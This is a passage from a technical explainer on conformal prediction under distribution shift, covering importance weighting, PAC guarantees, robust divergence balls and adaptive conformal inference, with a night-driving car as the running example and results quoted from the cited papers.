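Tibshirani and colleagues calculate the exact probability. If example i came from the target, the joint probability of the inputs is q(xᵢ) times the product of p(xⱼ) for all the others. Since q(xᵢ) = w(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ), this equals w(xᵢ) times the product of p over all n+1 inputs. That product is the same whichever example came from the target. So are the label probabilities, because covariate shift leaves them unchanged. Everything except the weight cancels, which leaves

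probability that example i is the new one = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

The threshold now depends on weights instead of counts. The method sorts the calibration examples by score and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the score at which the running total reaches a share 1−α of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight. The new input's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. When all the weights are equal, the threshold has the same rank as before.

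Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images were taken at night, and the car drives half the time at night. The calibration weights add up to 1,000, and a new night image adds 5. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of weights reaches 904.5, which is 90% of 1,005. The images above the threshold can therefore have a combined weight of at most 95.5, which allows up to 19 night images, 171 day images or some mixture. For the car that drives only at night, the day images have zero weight and the threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 night scores.

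Calibrating separately on night images would give the same result. But estimated weights don't require anyone to name the groups, because the classifier can detect any visible difference between the old images and the new ones.

The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1−α on the target, averaged over calibration sets, if the weights are correct and the source can produce every input that occurs in the target. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, because the formula divides by their sum.

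Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They resampled the test data to shift two of the variables, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted data. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests raised it to 91.0%. This was an easy case for logistic regression, because the true weights had exactly the form it fits. Random forests lacked this advantage, and their intervals were sometimes much longer. The forests also sometimes estimated a probability of exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so the team kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

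Reweighting also reduces the amount of useful data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

By this rule, the 1,000 images have an effective sample size of 360 for the car that drives half the time at night and 100 for the car that drives only at night. In the wing experiment, coverage varied more from split to split for the weighted method on shifted data than for the ordinary method on unshifted data. The two spreads were almost identical once Tibshirani and colleagues cut the ordinary method's calibration set to the effective sample size.

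### A PAC guarantee from rejection sampling

The weighted threshold still has only a marginal guarantee. Park and colleagues (2021) obtained a PAC guarantee by discarding calibration examples at random. If no weight exceeds b, their algorithm keeps each example with probability w(x)/b, a technique called rejection sampling that goes back to John von Neumann in 1951. An input has frequency p(x) in the source, so its frequency among the kept examples is proportional to p(x) · w(x) = q(x). The kept examples are therefore a labelled sample from the target distribution, and the binomial bound applies to them as if there had been no shift.

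The algorithm keeps one example in b on average. For the car that drives only at night, b = 10, and the algorithm keeps all the night images and discards all the day images. About 100 of 1,000 images remain, and at most 4 of them may be misses at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For the car that drives half the time at night, b = 5, and the algorithm keeps every night image and one day image in nine. About 200 images remain, and at most 12 of them may be misses.

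When the weights are uncertain, the algorithm uses an interval for each weight and assumes the worst case. For each candidate threshold, it assigns the upper end of the interval to examples that the prediction sets miss, which makes them more likely to be kept, and the lower end to examples that the sets cover. Keeping another missed example never lowers the binomial bound, and keeping another covered example never raises it, so this choice gives the highest bound that any weights within the intervals could produce.

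Suppose the developer knows that day images have a weight of 0, but knows only that the weight of a night image is between 8 and 12. Then b = 12, and the algorithm keeps every missed night image but only about two-thirds of the covered ones. With 100 night images and the same 5% for the binomial bound, it typically permits 2 misses instead of 4.

The guarantee can fail because some true weight lies outside its interval or because the calibration labels are unrepresentative. If the permitted probabilities of these failures are δ_w and δ_C, respectively, then the miss rate on the target distribution is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ_C − δ_w.

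To get the intervals, Park and colleagues sort images into ten bins by the classifier's estimate of the weight, then count the source and target images in each bin. If a bin contains 10% of 50,000 source images and 40% of 50,000 target images, its weight is about 4. With their experimental settings, the binomial bounds on the two percentages give an interval of roughly 3.6 to 4.5, which includes a small allowance, E, for differences in frequency within a bin.

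### Tests on drawings, infographics and distorted photographs

Park and colleagues tested the method on DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The source was a mixture of all six, and each target was a single style. They also used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels. Its targets were photographs with 13 kinds of artificial distortion and others with small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They set α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 and ran 100 trials for each shift. The table shows the average miss rate and, after the slash, the average number of labels in a set.

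| Target | Uncorrected PAC sets | Weighted conformal sets | PAC sets with weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% / 13.1 | 11.6% / 18.6 | 7.8% / 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% / 15.4 | 11.3% / 30.0 | 7.6% / 52.8 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% / 5.9 | 9.7% / 3.8 | 6.7% / 6.1 |
| Real images | 7.9% / 8.7 | 8.7% / 7.2 | 6.8% / 11.8 |
| Clip art | 10.5% / 10.2 | 10.1% / 10.9 | 6.0% / 25.7 |
| Infographics | 36.3% / 36.4 | 11.4% / 165.1 | 7.8% / 216.4 |
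| ImageNet, distorted | 12.7% / 9.3 | 11.1% / 67.0 | 6.1% / 35.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0% / 5.5 | 9.6% / 4.7 | 4.9% / 13.9 |

The largest correction was for infographics, where it cut the rate at which sets missed the true label from 36.3% to 7.8% but raised their average size from 36 to 216 of the 345 labels. The classifier's first guess was wrong for 71% of infographics, and reweighting could not make it better at recognising them. A planner could do little with a set that contains well over half of the possible labels.

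The correction can also be unnecessary, as it was for the adversarial images. An ordinary network misclassified 99.97% of them, but Park and colleagues adapted a network using unlabelled target images, which reduced the error to 28%. With that network, even the uncorrected prediction sets had an error rate below 10%, and the correction more than doubled the size of the sets. However, a developer without target labels would not have known that the smaller sets were good enough.

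Simpler versions of the method did worse. One skips the sampling and requires a miss rate of α/b on the source, which is safe but returned every possible label for four of the eight targets. Another uses the classifier's weights directly and returned all 1,000 labels for both ImageNet targets. A third uses the binned weights but ignores their uncertainty. It returned smaller sets, but they missed 10.3% to 10.7% of the time on sketches, paintings and infographics.

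The weighted conformal sets missed slightly more than 10% of the time on five of the eight targets. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes the true weights, because the experiment used a classifier's estimates. Errors in those estimates are a more likely explanation for most of the excess than variation between calibration sets. The theorem guarantees only an average over calibration sets, so single trials could exceed 10% even with perfect weights, but the figures in the table are averages over 100 trials.

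The corrected PAC sets stayed within the limit, and their average miss rates of 4.9% to 7.8% suggest that the method is conservative. But 100 trials are far too few to check a δ of 0.00001. A method that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent trials without a failure. The value of δ comes from the theorem, so it depends on the theorem's assumptions.

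### Keeping every calibration example

Rejection sampling is random, so two analysts with the same data can get different prediction sets. It can also waste data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which a small subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and nothing else changes. The weight is 21 for the subgroup and just under 1 for everyone else, so rejection sampling keeps only one calibration example in 21, even though the shift affects just 1% of the target.

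Pournaderi keeps every example and uses the weighted threshold, but at a stricter miss rate. How much stricter depends mainly on the average weight among the fraction α of target inputs with the largest weights, because in the worst case all the misses fall there. With α = 0.05, this fraction contains the whole subgroup and almost four times as many ordinary inputs, so the average weight is 5.2. By this measure, 10,000 calibration examples count as about 1,900, whereas rejection sampling would keep about 480.

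The proof needs only one standard inequality, which limits how likely a sum of independent, bounded terms is to stray from its mean. It applies because, if the chosen threshold is too low, the calibration examples below a certain fixed score must have more total weight than expected. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) gave an earlier bound with an unknown constant, so nobody could use it to certify a particular threshold. The new bounds are explicit. If α and δ are both 0.05 and the largest weight is 4, the simplest one needs 9,600 calibration examples to give an informative set, and a sharper one needs 1,100.

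The car that drives only at night gains little from this, because only the 100 night images are relevant evidence. Its weights are all either 0 or 10, which is the worst case for Pournaderi's method too.

### When the labels change in frequency

Reweighting also works for label shift, with a weight for each label instead of each input: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Podkopaev and Ramdas worked out the marginal version in 2021, assuming known weights. The weights are hard to estimate because the target data have no labels to count.

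A classifier's predictions on unlabeled data can be used to estimate the new class proportions. Suppose 40% of the source emails are spam, and a filter flags 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. In a new inbox, it flags 74% of all messages. Under label shift, the filter's two rates stay the same, so the new share of spam, s, must satisfy 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.74, which gives s = 0.8. Spam has a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and legitimate mail has a weight of 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33.

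With K labels there are K such equations. Their coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts label i when the true label is j. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) puts a binomial interval around each entry of the matrix and around the frequency of each predicted label in the target data. It then solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, and calculates the largest and smallest values that the intervals allow at each step. This gives an interval for each weight, and these intervals are the input to the rejection-sampling algorithm.

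These intervals have a firmer basis than those for covariate shift, because they come from counts of labels and predictions and need no allowance for variation within bins. But they require a classifier that distinguishes the labels well. If the filter flagged 55% of spam and 45% of legitimate mail, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged messages would change the estimated share of spam by ten points. The number of intervals also grows quickly with the number of labels. Ten labels need 110 intervals, and the 345 labels of DomainNet would need more than 119,000. Si and colleagues tested their method on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, heart-disease records and news articles, most with about 13 labels or fewer. They report that their prediction sets met the PAC guarantee and were smaller than those of several alternatives.

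A developer with enough calibration examples of every label can avoid the weights altogether by using separate thresholds, as Vovk did for spam.

### Weights in many dimensions

The wing data had five input variables, whereas a camera image has millions of pixel values. With so many variables, a classifier can often tell source from target almost perfectly, and small errors in its probabilities then cause large errors in the weights. For example, raising a probability from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99.

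*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested the effect of reweighting on five collections of molecules, each described by 64 features from a neural network. The test molecules were the 15% furthest from the centre of each collection. The paper reports the average gap between promised and actual coverage, for promised levels from 50% to 90%. Weights from a classifier cut this gap from 40.9 percentage points to 7.3 for Tox21, a collection about toxicity, but increased it from 18.5 points to 29.7 for a collection about drugs against HIV. A developer without target labels would not know whether the weights had reduced the gap or increased it.

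One remedy is to limit the weights. Laghuvarapu and colleagues cap each weight at 30 and choose the weights so that a rich family of functions of the molecules' features has similar averages on the weighted calibration set and the test set. This reduced the gap to 5.3 points for Tox21 and 8.7 for the HIV collection. Their theorem bounds the coverage error by the sum of two terms, one for the remaining mismatch and one that grows as the effective sample size shrinks. Capping the weights keeps the second term small but may increase the first. The bound also contains constants that depend on the unknown data distribution, so it is more useful for explaining how the method behaves than for certifying a particular prediction set.

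Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the weights at all. Their threshold is a function h(x) that varies with the input. They fit it to the calibration scores with a standard loss for estimating quantiles, plus a penalty that pulls a multiple of h towards the weight function w. The penalty appears to require w itself. But the average squared difference between h and w over the source is

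average of h² − 2 × average of w·h + average of w².

The source average of w·h equals the target average of h, by the identity from earlier. The last term does not depend on h, so it can't affect the fit. The developer therefore needs only the average of h² over source images and the average of h over target images, and can estimate both from unlabelled samples.

Coverage follows from h minimising the loss, because a small step from h in the direction of w then leaves the loss unchanged. With the quantile loss alone, this makes the weighted coverage on the source, which equals the coverage on the target, exactly 1−α. Joshi and colleagues prove that their version, with the penalty, also reaches the required coverage up to a small error. Their guarantee is marginal and requires a family of functions that can represent w well. They report better results than earlier methods on crime statistics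 and an image-classification task.

### The smoothness constant

Park and colleagues' intervals are valid only if E, the allowance for differences within a bin, is large enough. Very small bins would ensure this, but the number of bins would grow exponentially with the number of features, and their network has 2,048 features. They use ten bins and set E to 0.001 by hand, acknowledging that there is no systematic way to choose E.

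They argue that the choice mattered little in practice, since the sets stayed within the 10% limit even with E = 0. This is reassuring for the shifts they tested, but checking the limit required labels from the target distribution, which a developer who needs this method doesn't have.

Some assumption about the shift is unavoidable. In *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) proved that if the weights are unknown, a method with a PAC guarantee for every possible covariate shift must produce nearly useless sets, which include almost any given answer with probability at least 1 − α − δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a set for a pedestrian's position would have to include almost any given point in the city at least 85% of the time.

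The guarantee is therefore only asymptotic, meaning that the confidence approaches 1−δ as the amount of data grows. The method estimates two functions of the input, its weight and its probability of a miss. It averages the predicted miss probabilities over the target inputs, then corrects this average using the weighted errors in these predictions on the source data.

Suppose the miss model predicts a 50% miss rate for night images, but the true rate is 55%. The first average is then 50% for the car that drives only at night. Night images make up a tenth of the source data, have a weight of 10 and are missed 5 points more often than predicted. The correction is 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5 points, which brings the total to the correct 55%. If the miss model had been right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero, so the weights would not have mattered.

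This property, which statisticians call double robustness, applies to the estimate of the miss rate, but the confidence bound generally needs both functions to converge to the truth. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than the usual n^(−1/2), and a faster rate for one can make up for a slower rate for the other. Qiu and colleagues report that the method reached its intended coverage in simulations and on data about HIV risk in South Africa, with urban and rural communities as the source and communities on the edges of cities as the target. However, a developer cannot tell from the theorem how close the confidence is to 1−δ at any particular sample size.

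### Inputs that the source never contained

If the source never produces snow, then p(x) = 0 for every snowy image and the weight is infinite. A classifier would still estimate a large weight, but there would be no snowy calibration image to apply it to. Suppose snow makes up 20% of the target and the prediction sets miss 10% of the time on everything else. If they always missed in snow, the overall miss rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%.

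Park and colleagues faced this problem with the distorted ImageNet photographs. They trained the network to give clean and distorted images similar features, and calculated weights for the features instead of the images. This makes finite weights possible, but the covariate-shift assumption must now hold for the features. If the network gives a foggy lorry the same features as a clean bus, the right label for those features differs between source and target, and the theorem no longer applies. The low miss rate of 6.1% suggests that any such mismatches did little harm in their test.

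Another response is to make no prediction for such inputs. A selective version of the method from Laghuvarapu and colleagues selects the half of the test molecules that the calibration data can best represent and calculates weights only for that half. The coverage gap fell to 1.5 points for Tox21 and 1.3 for the HIV collection, but it was still 21.3 points for a collection that records whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain.

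## The view that the guarantee should cover a worst case

Reweighting needs images from the new conditions, but the developer has none before the first night delivery and may not know that the car will ever work at night. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, argue that the developer should still expect some shift. They point to researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by carefully repeating the original procedures. The accuracy of published classifiers still dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. Cauchois and colleagues also see no reason to expect pure covariate shift, since more general shifts are just as plausible in practice.

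Proponents of this view pick a distance between distributions and a radius ρ, then make the prediction sets large enough for every target distribution within that radius of the source. This requires no data from the target, and it allows the labels to change as well as the inputs. Because the sets must cover the least favourable target, their size depends heavily on which distance the developer picks.

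### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is also the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

Once calibration has fixed the threshold, a miss, where the set leaves out the true answer, is one such event. If the source and target are at most ρ apart, the probability of a miss differs between them by at most ρ. A method with coverage 1−α on the source therefore has coverage of at least 1−α−ρ on the target.

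The argument holds for any kind of change, including a joint shift. For example, after the software update that makes a copy command delete files, the distance is at most 0.03 if the agent uses this command in 3% of its actions and nothing else changes. Coverage then falls by at most three percentage points, so the developer can keep 90% coverage by calibrating for a miss rate of 7% instead of 10%.

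The PAC version adds a term for unlucky calibration data. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, show that with probability at least 1−δ over n calibration examples, coverage on the target is at least

1 − α − ρ − √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For δ = 0.05, the last term is 13.6 percentage points with 100 examples and 4.3 with 1,000. The binomial rule makes better use of the data. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the developer applies that rule at a miss rate of 5% and can leave 38 calibration examples outside, while the formula above would allow only about 7. With no shift, the binomial rule would allow 84.

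Total variation suits faults that replace a small share of the inputs with something arbitrary, such as a loose cable that ruins 2% of the camera's frames. It works badly for the night deliveries. Night images make up 10% of the calibration mix and 100% of the target, so the distance is 0.9. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on the target would require 180% coverage on the source, which is impossible, so the sets must contain every possible answer. Even an increase in night driving from 10% to 20% uses up the whole permitted miss rate, because the guarantee must hold even if the extra tenth consists entirely of misses.

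Only the scores matter for coverage, and their distributions may be closer together than those of the images. But this doesn't help with the night deliveries, where the detector's miss rate rises from 10% to 55%, so the score distributions are at least 0.45 apart.

### Calibration data that drift

A car's calibration data may themselves come from a changing world, with examples from last year, last month and yesterday. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) extend the total-variation argument to this case. They set a weighted threshold as Tibshirani and colleagues do, but give calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and the new example a weight of 1. These weights depend on when an example was recorded, unlike importance weights, which depend on what it shows. The developer fixes the weights wᵢ in advance and doesn't need to know how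 the data are changing.

The proof asks how much the joint distribution of all the data changes when the new example swaps places with example i. If the data are exchangeable, it doesn't change at all. Otherwise, the loss of coverage is at most the weighted average of these changes. For independent examples this gives

loss of coverage ≤ 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new one. If all the calibration examples share one distribution, this is about twice the loss in the simpler argument, but here every example may have its own.

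If each weight is λ times the next, so that older examples count for less, and the distribution moves by at most d at each step, then the loss of coverage is at most 2d/(1−λ). With λ = 0.99 and d = 0.0001, that is two percentage points. A smaller λ lowers this bound but leaves less data, and λ = 0.99 already gives an effective sample size of only about 200. After a sudden change k steps ago, the loss is at most λᵏ, so the bound gives no protection on the first night, then falls to 37 points after 100 new labelled examples and 5 points after 300.

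Barber and colleagues tested λ = 0.99 on simulated data and on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows coverage and, after the slash, the average interval width.

| Data | Ordinary method | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0% / 3.31 | 90.7% / 3.39 | 90.7% / 3.42 |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% / 5.99 | 88.4% / 6.83 | 90.6% / 4.13 |
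| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% / 3.73 | 88.8% / 4.29 | 90.7% / 3.45 |
| Electricity | 85.2% / 0.565 | 89.0% / 0.606 | 89.3% / 0.527 |

Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Also fitting the model mainly to recent data made the intervals narrower than the ordinary method's in all three changing datasets, so a better model and a more cautious threshold worked well together.

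The drift simulation's settings imply a movement of about 0.0005 per step, for which the bound guarantees only about 80% coverage. The measured coverage was much higher. For real data, nobody knows the rate of drift, so the bound can't be calculated. Barber and colleagues say that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights. They add that if the new example is nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

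### Limits on the importance weights

Total variation allows more shifts than necessary when only the mix of familiar conditions changes, because it lets probability move to inputs that the source never produces. An f-divergence instead measures the shift as the source average of f(w), where w is now the importance weight of an input and its label together, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, f(w) = w · ln w. This grows faster than w, so very large weights use up the radius quickly, and an infinite weight is impossible.

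Cauchois and colleagues show that the developer can ignore almost everything about the two distributions. For coverage, each example only has to count as covered or missed. Grouping outcomes in this way never increases an f-divergence. If the source coverage is β and the target coverage is z, a KL radius of ρ therefore implies

z · ln(z/β) + (1−z) · ln((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ.

The smallest z that satisfies this is the worst possible coverage on the target. Some target reaches it, namely the one that gives all the covered examples one weight and all the missed examples a larger one. The developer then looks for the β at which the worst coverage is exactly 1−α, and uses that quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold. (With f(w) = ½|w−1| the same steps give β−ρ, as *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes, which is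 the total-variation result again.)

Take α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Trying values of β shows that 96.9% works, because

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.969) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.031) ≈ −0.066 + 0.117 ≈ 0.05.

The developer should therefore allow a miss rate of 3.1% on the source distribution. With 1,000 calibration examples, this allows about 31 misses instead of about 100, with a small correction for the finite sample size.

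A KL radius of 0.05 just covers an increase in night driving from 10% to a little over 20%. With total variation, the same increase required prediction sets that contain every answer. The next table gives the source miss rates that would guarantee 90% coverage for three amounts of night driving. Its last column assumes that the developer knows the largest importance weight and divides α by it.

| Night driving | Total variation distance | KL divergence | Source miss rate, from KL | Source miss rate, from largest weight |
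|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.044 | 3.4% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.023% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4 in a trillion | 1% |

The KL guarantee requires more than 4,000 calibration examples before it permits an informative set for the car that drives half the time at night, and hundreds of billions for the car that drives only at night. This many examples are necessary because the KL ball also contains targets in which rare misses have weights far above 10. A developer who knows that no weight exceeds 10 can exclude these targets and needs only a 1% miss rate.

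If the developer underestimates the radius, the guarantee weakens gradually. If the developer calibrates for a KL radius of 0.05 and the car then drives half the time at night, at a divergence of 0.51, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 68%. The actual coverage would be at least 84%, because night images have a weight of only 5, so the source miss rate of 3.1% can increase at most fivefold.

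Coverage in the first experiments also exceeded what the theorem guarantees. Cauchois and colleagues tilted the test inputs of nine regression datasets along their main direction of variation, with a coverage target of 95%. Ordinary conformal intervals often fell short. The team then used a radius of 0.01 in the χ² divergence, which is based on the squared difference between w and 1. This raised the required source coverage to about 97% and brought average coverage above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had failed, even though the shifts reported for these five, from 0.02 to 3.65, were all outside the radius. The shifts were in one direction, whereas the theorem allows for a shift concentrated on the cases the intervals miss.

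*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that using a single radius for changes in both inputs and labels makes the prediction sets larger than necessary, and it treats the two kinds of change separately. For example, a developer with unlabelled night images could reweight for the new mix of scenes and keep a small radius for changes in how people behave.

### Small movements of every input

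Suppose a knock tilts the car's camera slightly. Every image changes a little, and a classifier could probably tell the new images from the old ones almost perfectly. The total variation distance between the old and new image distributions is then close to 1, and the KL divergence may be infinite, even if the detector works almost as well as before.

Wasserstein distances measure how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into another. In the ∞-Wasserstein version, two distributions are within ε of each other if no outcome has to move by more than ε. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines this distance with total variation. The resulting ball contains every target distribution that can be reached by moving a share ρ of the outcomes any distance and the rest by at most ε. It reduces to a total variation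 ball when ε = 0 and to an ∞-Wasserstein ball when ρ = 0.

When ε measures movement in the score, the worst-case threshold is

(quantile of the source scores at level 1−α+ρ) + ε.

In the worst case, every score rises by ε, and a share ρ of all scores moves from below the threshold to above it. Suppose the tilt changes the error in a pedestrian's forecast position by at most 10 centimetres, and a loose cable ruins another 2% of the frames. With α = 0.1, the developer takes the 92% quantile of the calibration errors and adds 10 centimetres. If that quantile is 84 centimetres, the car should use discs with a radius of 94 centimetres. If ρ reaches α, the sets again have to contain every answer.

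To bound the change in scores, the developer needs a constant k such that moving an image by ε changes its score by at most kε. For a neural network, a k that holds everywhere is usually much larger than the typical ratio of score change to image change. Aolaritei and colleagues found such bounds too loose and set k = 2 because this was enough in their tests. They added noise to every pixel of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from ImageNet, and replaced up to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage as the corruption increased, while the coverage of their prediction sets stayed above 90%. This is good evidence that the method works on these collections, but the theorem does not guarantee the result when k is chosen this way.

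They also tested a natural shift with iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, using test images from cameras in new locations. Nobody could calculate ε or ρ for this shift, so they scanned values of ε from 0 to 2 and of ρ from 0 to 0.02. The smallest pairs that reached 90% coverage gave prediction sets of about 7 classes. A planner could use sets of that size, but finding the right pair required labels for images from the new cameras.

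A Wasserstein ball can also account for sampling error. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) centres the ball on the calibration sample and makes it wide enough to contain the true source distribution with a chosen probability. This gives a guarantee for a single calibration set, as a PAC method does. But the formula for the radius requires the values to lie in a bounded interval and their density to stay above some positive number, while the binomial rule requires neither.

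The best distance depends on the expected shift. KL divergence suits a new mix of familiar scenes, while Wasserstein distance suits a dirty lens or a slightly misaligned sensor. For small adversarial changes to an image, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) finds that KL and most other f-divergences give looser bounds than methods built for such changes. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball covers both small changes and rare large ones, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this ball and f-divergence balls in a motion planner.

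### The choice of radius

All of these theorems assume that the target distribution is within a radius ρ of the source. The developer chooses ρ, and the calibration data can't show whether the next shift will stay within it. The guarantee doesn't apply if ρ is too small, while an overly large ρ makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring question they leave open.

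They suggest estimating it from differences within the calibration data, on the grounds that the future may differ from the past as much as parts of the past differ from each other. One of their algorithms works as follows:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. Along each direction, find the slab of inputs with the worst coverage, among slabs that hold at least a certain share of the data, such as a third.
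3. Raise the threshold until coverage in the worst slab reaches 1−α for most directions, such as 95% of them.
4. Calculate the radius that would have given the same threshold.

A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which the scores rise most. Sets that cover every subgroup at the required rate also cover any mixture of those subgroups at that rate.

The team tested this on rebuilt test sets. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. The estimated radii raised coverage on both without making the sets much larger. This is encouraging because nobody designed these shifts to suit the method, but they are milder than a change from day to night.

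For the night car, the result depends on the minimum size of a slab. If the minimum is a third of the data, a slab that contains all the night images must also contain more than twice as many day images. The original detector misses 20% of the time in such a slab, if its day images are typical. Raising the threshold until the slab's miss rate falls to 10% would still leave a miss rate between 22% and 33% at night. A minimum of a tenth of the data would allow a slab with only night images, but the developer has to choose that number too, and smaller slabs give noisier estimates.

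A fleet operator with labelled data from earlier moves could instead measure how far the scores shifted each time and use the largest shift as the radius. As with the benchmark distortions, this limits the chance of a larger shift only if the past moves and the next one are exchangeable. The assumption is then about how the operator chooses new routes, which may be easier to judge than the size of the shift.

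A developer can also choose the prediction set first and report how much shift it withstands. Cauchois and colleagues show that each threshold has a largest radius of shift within which the coverage guarantee holds. Suppose the planner can work with discs of up to one metre around each pedestrian's forecast position, and these discs contain the true position in 97% of source cases. Leaving sampling error aside, coverage then stays at or above 90% for any total variation distance up to 0.07, or any KL divergence up to 0.053. If only the share of night driving changes, the total variation limit allows it to rise from 10% to 17%, and the KL limit allows it to rise to 21%.

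An operator who plans to use the car only at night can check that plan against these limits. The KL divergence would be 2.3, more than forty times the limit, so the operator would know before the first delivery that the certificate doesn't apply. This check is harder when nobody can describe the shift in advance. For example, an operator who expects "a bad winter" has no obvious way to express that as a KL divergence.

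## The view that errors should be corrected as they occur

An operator who can't predict how severe a winter will be can still track how often the prediction sets miss the true outcome once winter comes. Sometimes the true outcome becomes known without anyone having to label the data. For example, if a car forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second, its cameras record the true position one second later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) argues that an agent that soon learns the truth can keep adjusting its sets without a model of the shift. The paper's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but it applies to the average miss rate over time, not to any particular prediction.

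### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold for a fixed miss rate α. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets it for a level α(t) that changes at every step t. The level starts at α. After each prediction the agent sees the true answer and updates the level:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size the developer chooses. The set contains every possible answer when the level is 0 or below, and is empty when the level is 1 or above.

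With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to 0.055, 0.01 and then −0.035, so the next set contains every possible outcome. Such a set can't miss, so the level rises by 0.005 per step and is positive again after eight steps.

This also explains why the level can't run away. It falls only after a miss, and a miss is possible only if the level was above 0. One miss lowers it by less than γ, so it always stays above −γ. By the same reasoning at the other end, it stays below 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

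α(T+1) = α + γ · (αT − number of misses).

Since α(T+1) is greater than −γ, it follows that

number of misses − αT < (α + γ)/γ.

Dividing by T shows that the average miss rate exceeds α by less than (α + γ)/(γT). For γ = 0.05 this bound is 3/T, so the excess is below 0.01 after 300 steps. For γ = 0.005 it is 21/T, and reaching the same margin takes 2,100 steps. Gibbs and Candès state a two-sided bound that also limits how overcautious the sets can be. It is looser, at 19/T and 181/T, because a level that starts at 0.1 is much further from 1 than from 0.

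The proof uses no probabilities and doesn't require exchangeability, importance weights or a radius. It holds even if an adversary picks the data, but only if the method can output sets that contain every possible answer. A developer might cap the size of the sets to keep them useful, but Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that ACI then loses its guarantee, because the sets can miss indefinitely if the answers move beyond the cap.

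A larger step size γ lets the level adapt faster but makes it fluctuate more. When the hypothetical detector switches to night driving, its miss rate jumps from 10% to 55%. The level then initially falls by an average of 0.0225 per step if γ = 0.05, or 0.00225 if γ = 0.005. At those rates, it would fall from 0.1 to zero in about 4 steps or about 44 steps, respectively.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI with γ = 0.005 on the daily volatility of stocks, with a coverage target of 90%. A fixed level failed badly for some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI did well on all 12 stocks they examined, and its coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than if each set had missed independently with a 10% chance. They also replayed the 2020 US election night, predicting the vote in about 3,000 counties from east to west. With a fixed level, coverage dropped whenever the count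 reached a new time zone, while ACI stayed near 90%. ACI's performance still depended on the score, and its coverage on the stocks varied much more when they scored forecasts by raw error instead of error relative to the predicted volatility.

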